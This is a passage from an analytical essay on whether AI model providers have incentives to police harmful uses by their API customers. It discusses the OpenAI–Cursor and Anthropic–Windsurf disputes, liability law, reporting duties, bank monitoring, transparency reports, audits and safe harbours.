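OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service by using OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of any violation. But their contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so it had to decide before it could see how the new owner would behave.

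That is a reasonable ground for caution, but SpaceX is also a competitor. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* described the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk had sued OpenAI and lost in May.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor, and instead extended the deadline when November 12 arrived (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product, adds the newest ones, and strengthens protections around how OpenAI's outputs can be used. OpenAI said technical progress by both companies had made this possible.

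Outsiders don't know what the protections are, so they can't judge whether the threat helped enforcement. It did if the protections let OpenAI check what happens to its outputs. If they are mainly new promises, OpenAI accepted the word of a company that it had said in August it couldn't trust.

The cutoff probably would not have prevented much copying. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices, and SpaceX's editor would still have received the models' answers. OpenAI would, however, have had an account for each programmer and could have monitored them separately.

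OpenAI also treated Cursor differently from how it would usually treat a small developer. Cursor had 76 days' notice, an extension and a negotiated settlement, while the homework app would usually have seven days to stop its high-risk requests. The cases aren't equivalent, because Cursor had broken no rule and many programmers depended on it. Even so, a large customer can bargain over conditions of access that a two-person start-up has to accept.

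Anthropic's restriction of Windsurf, another AI code editor, had less to do with safety. In June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of the company's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of misuse. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that the company wanted to reserve its limited computing power for lasting partners. The sale to OpenAI fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

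A supplier is generally free to choose its customers, and Kaplan was at least candid about the reason. But safety enforcement is harder when developers see providers use the same power to choose customers and to enforce safety rules. A developer warned about harmful content may suspect that the provider wants to launch a similar product, and may hesitate to answer questions about how its own product works.

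OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries raises the same suspicion. Huxiu reads it as a way to get rid of resellers that undercut OpenAI's prices. This explanation and the safety reason could both be true, since an unapproved reseller can take sales and also hide abusers. OpenAI has not published its approvals, which would be better evidence of its motives than its announcement. Huxiu's reading would look weaker if OpenAI approved cheap routers that monitor their customers well, and much stronger if it rejected those and approved expensive routers with poor monitoring.

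### Whether knowledge creates liability

The law can make looking away more or less attractive, depending on how it treats a company that finds harmful uses of its service. In 1991, an American court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried because it hadn't reviewed the contents and had no reason to know about them. In 1995, another American court held that Prodigy, a similar service, could be liable for a defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A company could conclude from the two decisions that reviewing what users posted would increase its legal risk.

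Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most claims over content that someone else provided. It also protects them when they remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 probably doesn't cover a model provider. The hotel guest's fake review comes from the provider's own model, so a court might well decide that the provider helped create it.

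Without that protection, a provider's liability could depend heavily on what it knew. A mother sued the companion-app company Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the lawsuit proceed. One claim was that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, including by supplying the computing services it ran on. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never established what Google knew or whether that would have made it liable.

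Knowing that some customers misuse a service is usually not enough for that kind of claim. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's accounts. The Court wanted evidence that the companies had consciously taken part in the wrongdoing. A provider that knew only that some reviews generated with its API must be fake would be in a similar position. A provider that had read a particular customer's system prompt, understood the fraud and kept taking the customer's money would be at greater legal risk.

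American law limits how far a provider can protect itself by staying ignorant. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that someone can be treated as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A provider whose software had flagged an account 500 times could therefore struggle to defend an instruction not to investigate it. Negligence claims may not require actual knowledge, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have found out.

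A provider is usually safest legally if it investigates and acts on what it finds, and it is most exposed if it finds something serious and does nothing. A provider that doubts it would drop its biggest customers therefore has a legal reason not to investigate them, as well as a financial one.

### Duties to report and duties to search

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, an online service that actually knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the clearing house NCMEC. Since 2024, the largest services can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones. The section explicitly doesn't require services to monitor their users or search for such material.

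So a provider that never scans uploaded images has less to report and breaks no duty under that section. There is a constitutional reason not to require scanning. If the government ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and defendants could argue that the searches needed a warrant, which could make the evidence unusable. Anthropic and OpenAI both search voluntarily, which avoids this problem but lets them decide how much to search.

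The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to tell regulators, and the businesses that build on their models, which usage policy applies. But as Klyman observes, the Act doesn't require them to enforce that policy. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and track and report serious incidents. If a talking toy led to a child's serious injury, that might count as a serious incident, but explicit answers alone probably would not.

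Regulators have been able to fine providers for breaking these rules since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, 60 times the loss assumed in the invented example. But the fine would be for failing to manage the model's risks, and a regulator would have trouble showing that neglecting one toymaker amounted to such a failure.

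China has gone furthest in requiring enforcement. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against users who break the law, for instance by warning them, limiting what they can do or ending the service. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance also lists 31 risks that providers must address, including content that subverts state power. Whether compulsory enforcement does good therefore depends on the rules being enforced, because a government can make providers watch for dissent as well as fraud.

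### Why banks look

American banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones, and they can be punished if their monitoring programmes are inadequate. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate one, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, while executives held the programme's budget flat. Three criminal networks had moved over $670 million through the bank's accounts.

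A rule like this raises the expected cost of looking away because a regulator can penalize the provider even without a scandal. Suppose a regulator had a 10% chance of discovering that a provider had ignored a flagged customer, and could fine it $4 million. For the large customer in the table, that would add $400,000 to the $200,000 expected cost of a scandal. The total of $600,000 would exceed the $520,000 cost of acting.

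Fear of these penalties has also made banks overcautious. American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, many of them probably to protect themselves. Banks also close the accounts of whole groups of customers that seem risky, such as small money-transfer businesses and charities working in war zones, because the profit on each doesn't justify the cost of checking it. Under a similar rule, a model provider might drop every small developer of children's apps. The homework app's developer would lose access to the model despite having done nothing wrong, while a large toymaker could afford the paperwork and keep its access.

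### Publishing enforcement figures

Mandatory reports require the fewest resources of the main proposals. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed that AI companies regularly publish structured information about their models, as social media companies have long done about takedown requests and policy enforcement. Anthropic has taken a voluntary step in that direction by publishing ban totals every six months, but it doesn't list developers and subscribers separately.

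A report that tested the incentive model would count developers separately and group them by how much they spend. For each group, it would give the number of serious violations the provider confirmed, how long the provider took to act, and whether the provider learned of each product from its own monitoring or from someone else. None of this requires naming a customer. The highest-spending group may have only a handful of violators, so the provider could combine several years of data to avoid identifying anyone.

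If providers published only the number of accounts they banned, a provider could improve its figures by closing thousands of trivial accounts while leaving one lucrative fraud alone. The number of harmful products that outsiders found first would be harder to manipulate, but publishing it would penalise a provider that made outside research easy. Regulators would have to read both figures together and ask about sudden changes.

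### Letting auditors open the files

A provider that avoids investigating some customers can still publish accurate statistics about the cases it opens. An auditor could check for neglected cases by drawing a random sample of flagged accounts, including accounts the provider never investigated. Suppose the auditor found 100 serious violators among low-paying customers and 100 among high-paying ones. If the provider had acted within a month against 60 of the low-paying violators but only 30 of the high-paying ones, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

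The auditor would have to confirm the violations before comparing the groups. Large security firms, for example, attract many false flags, so a provider might have good reasons for leaving them alone. The auditor would also need to read private conversations, which aren't stored under some customers' contracts.

An auditor could also open ordinary developer accounts, build a few products that break the rules, send them artificial traffic, and measure how long the provider takes to notice. PIRG's mock teddy bears tested only sign-up, but a test that ran for several months could cover monitoring as well. It would cost little and would not expose real children to the products. To learn whether a customer's spending affects enforcement, the auditor could make some of the fake customers spend much more than others.

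An auditor that the provider chooses and pays is not fully independent, because it could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. The provider has the same conflict of interest with its own large customers. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the provider for the work.

### Protecting those who look

Safe harbours are promises not to punish people for certain conduct. One kind would protect outside researchers, as Longpre and colleagues proposed. Klyman cites their finding that none of seven major companies comprehensively exempted researchers from its usage policy. Protecting researchers raises the chance that a hidden problem becomes public, which increases *p* without requiring the provider to do anything.

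Another kind of legal protection would cover the provider itself. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a useful example. A hosting company doesn't lose its protection from liability under the Act merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith. If it finds some, it must act quickly or lose the protection for that content. However, it is doubtful that the Act treats an ordinary model API as a hosting service.

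A similar rule for model providers would remove the legal reason to avoid opening a file, because the legal risk would come from ignoring the contents. A provider would still lose profit by cutting off a large customer. The rule could also protect a provider that made only a cursory search, so a legislature would have to decide how thorough a search must be to qualify.

Lawmakers could instead make providers pay for more of the harm their customers cause. In the invented hotel case, a provider that owed part of the guests' $1 million would have to include that share in its calculation. But if even providers that monitored carefully were liable, they might refuse developers whose products they couldn't fully inspect, and some of those developers would move to downloaded models.
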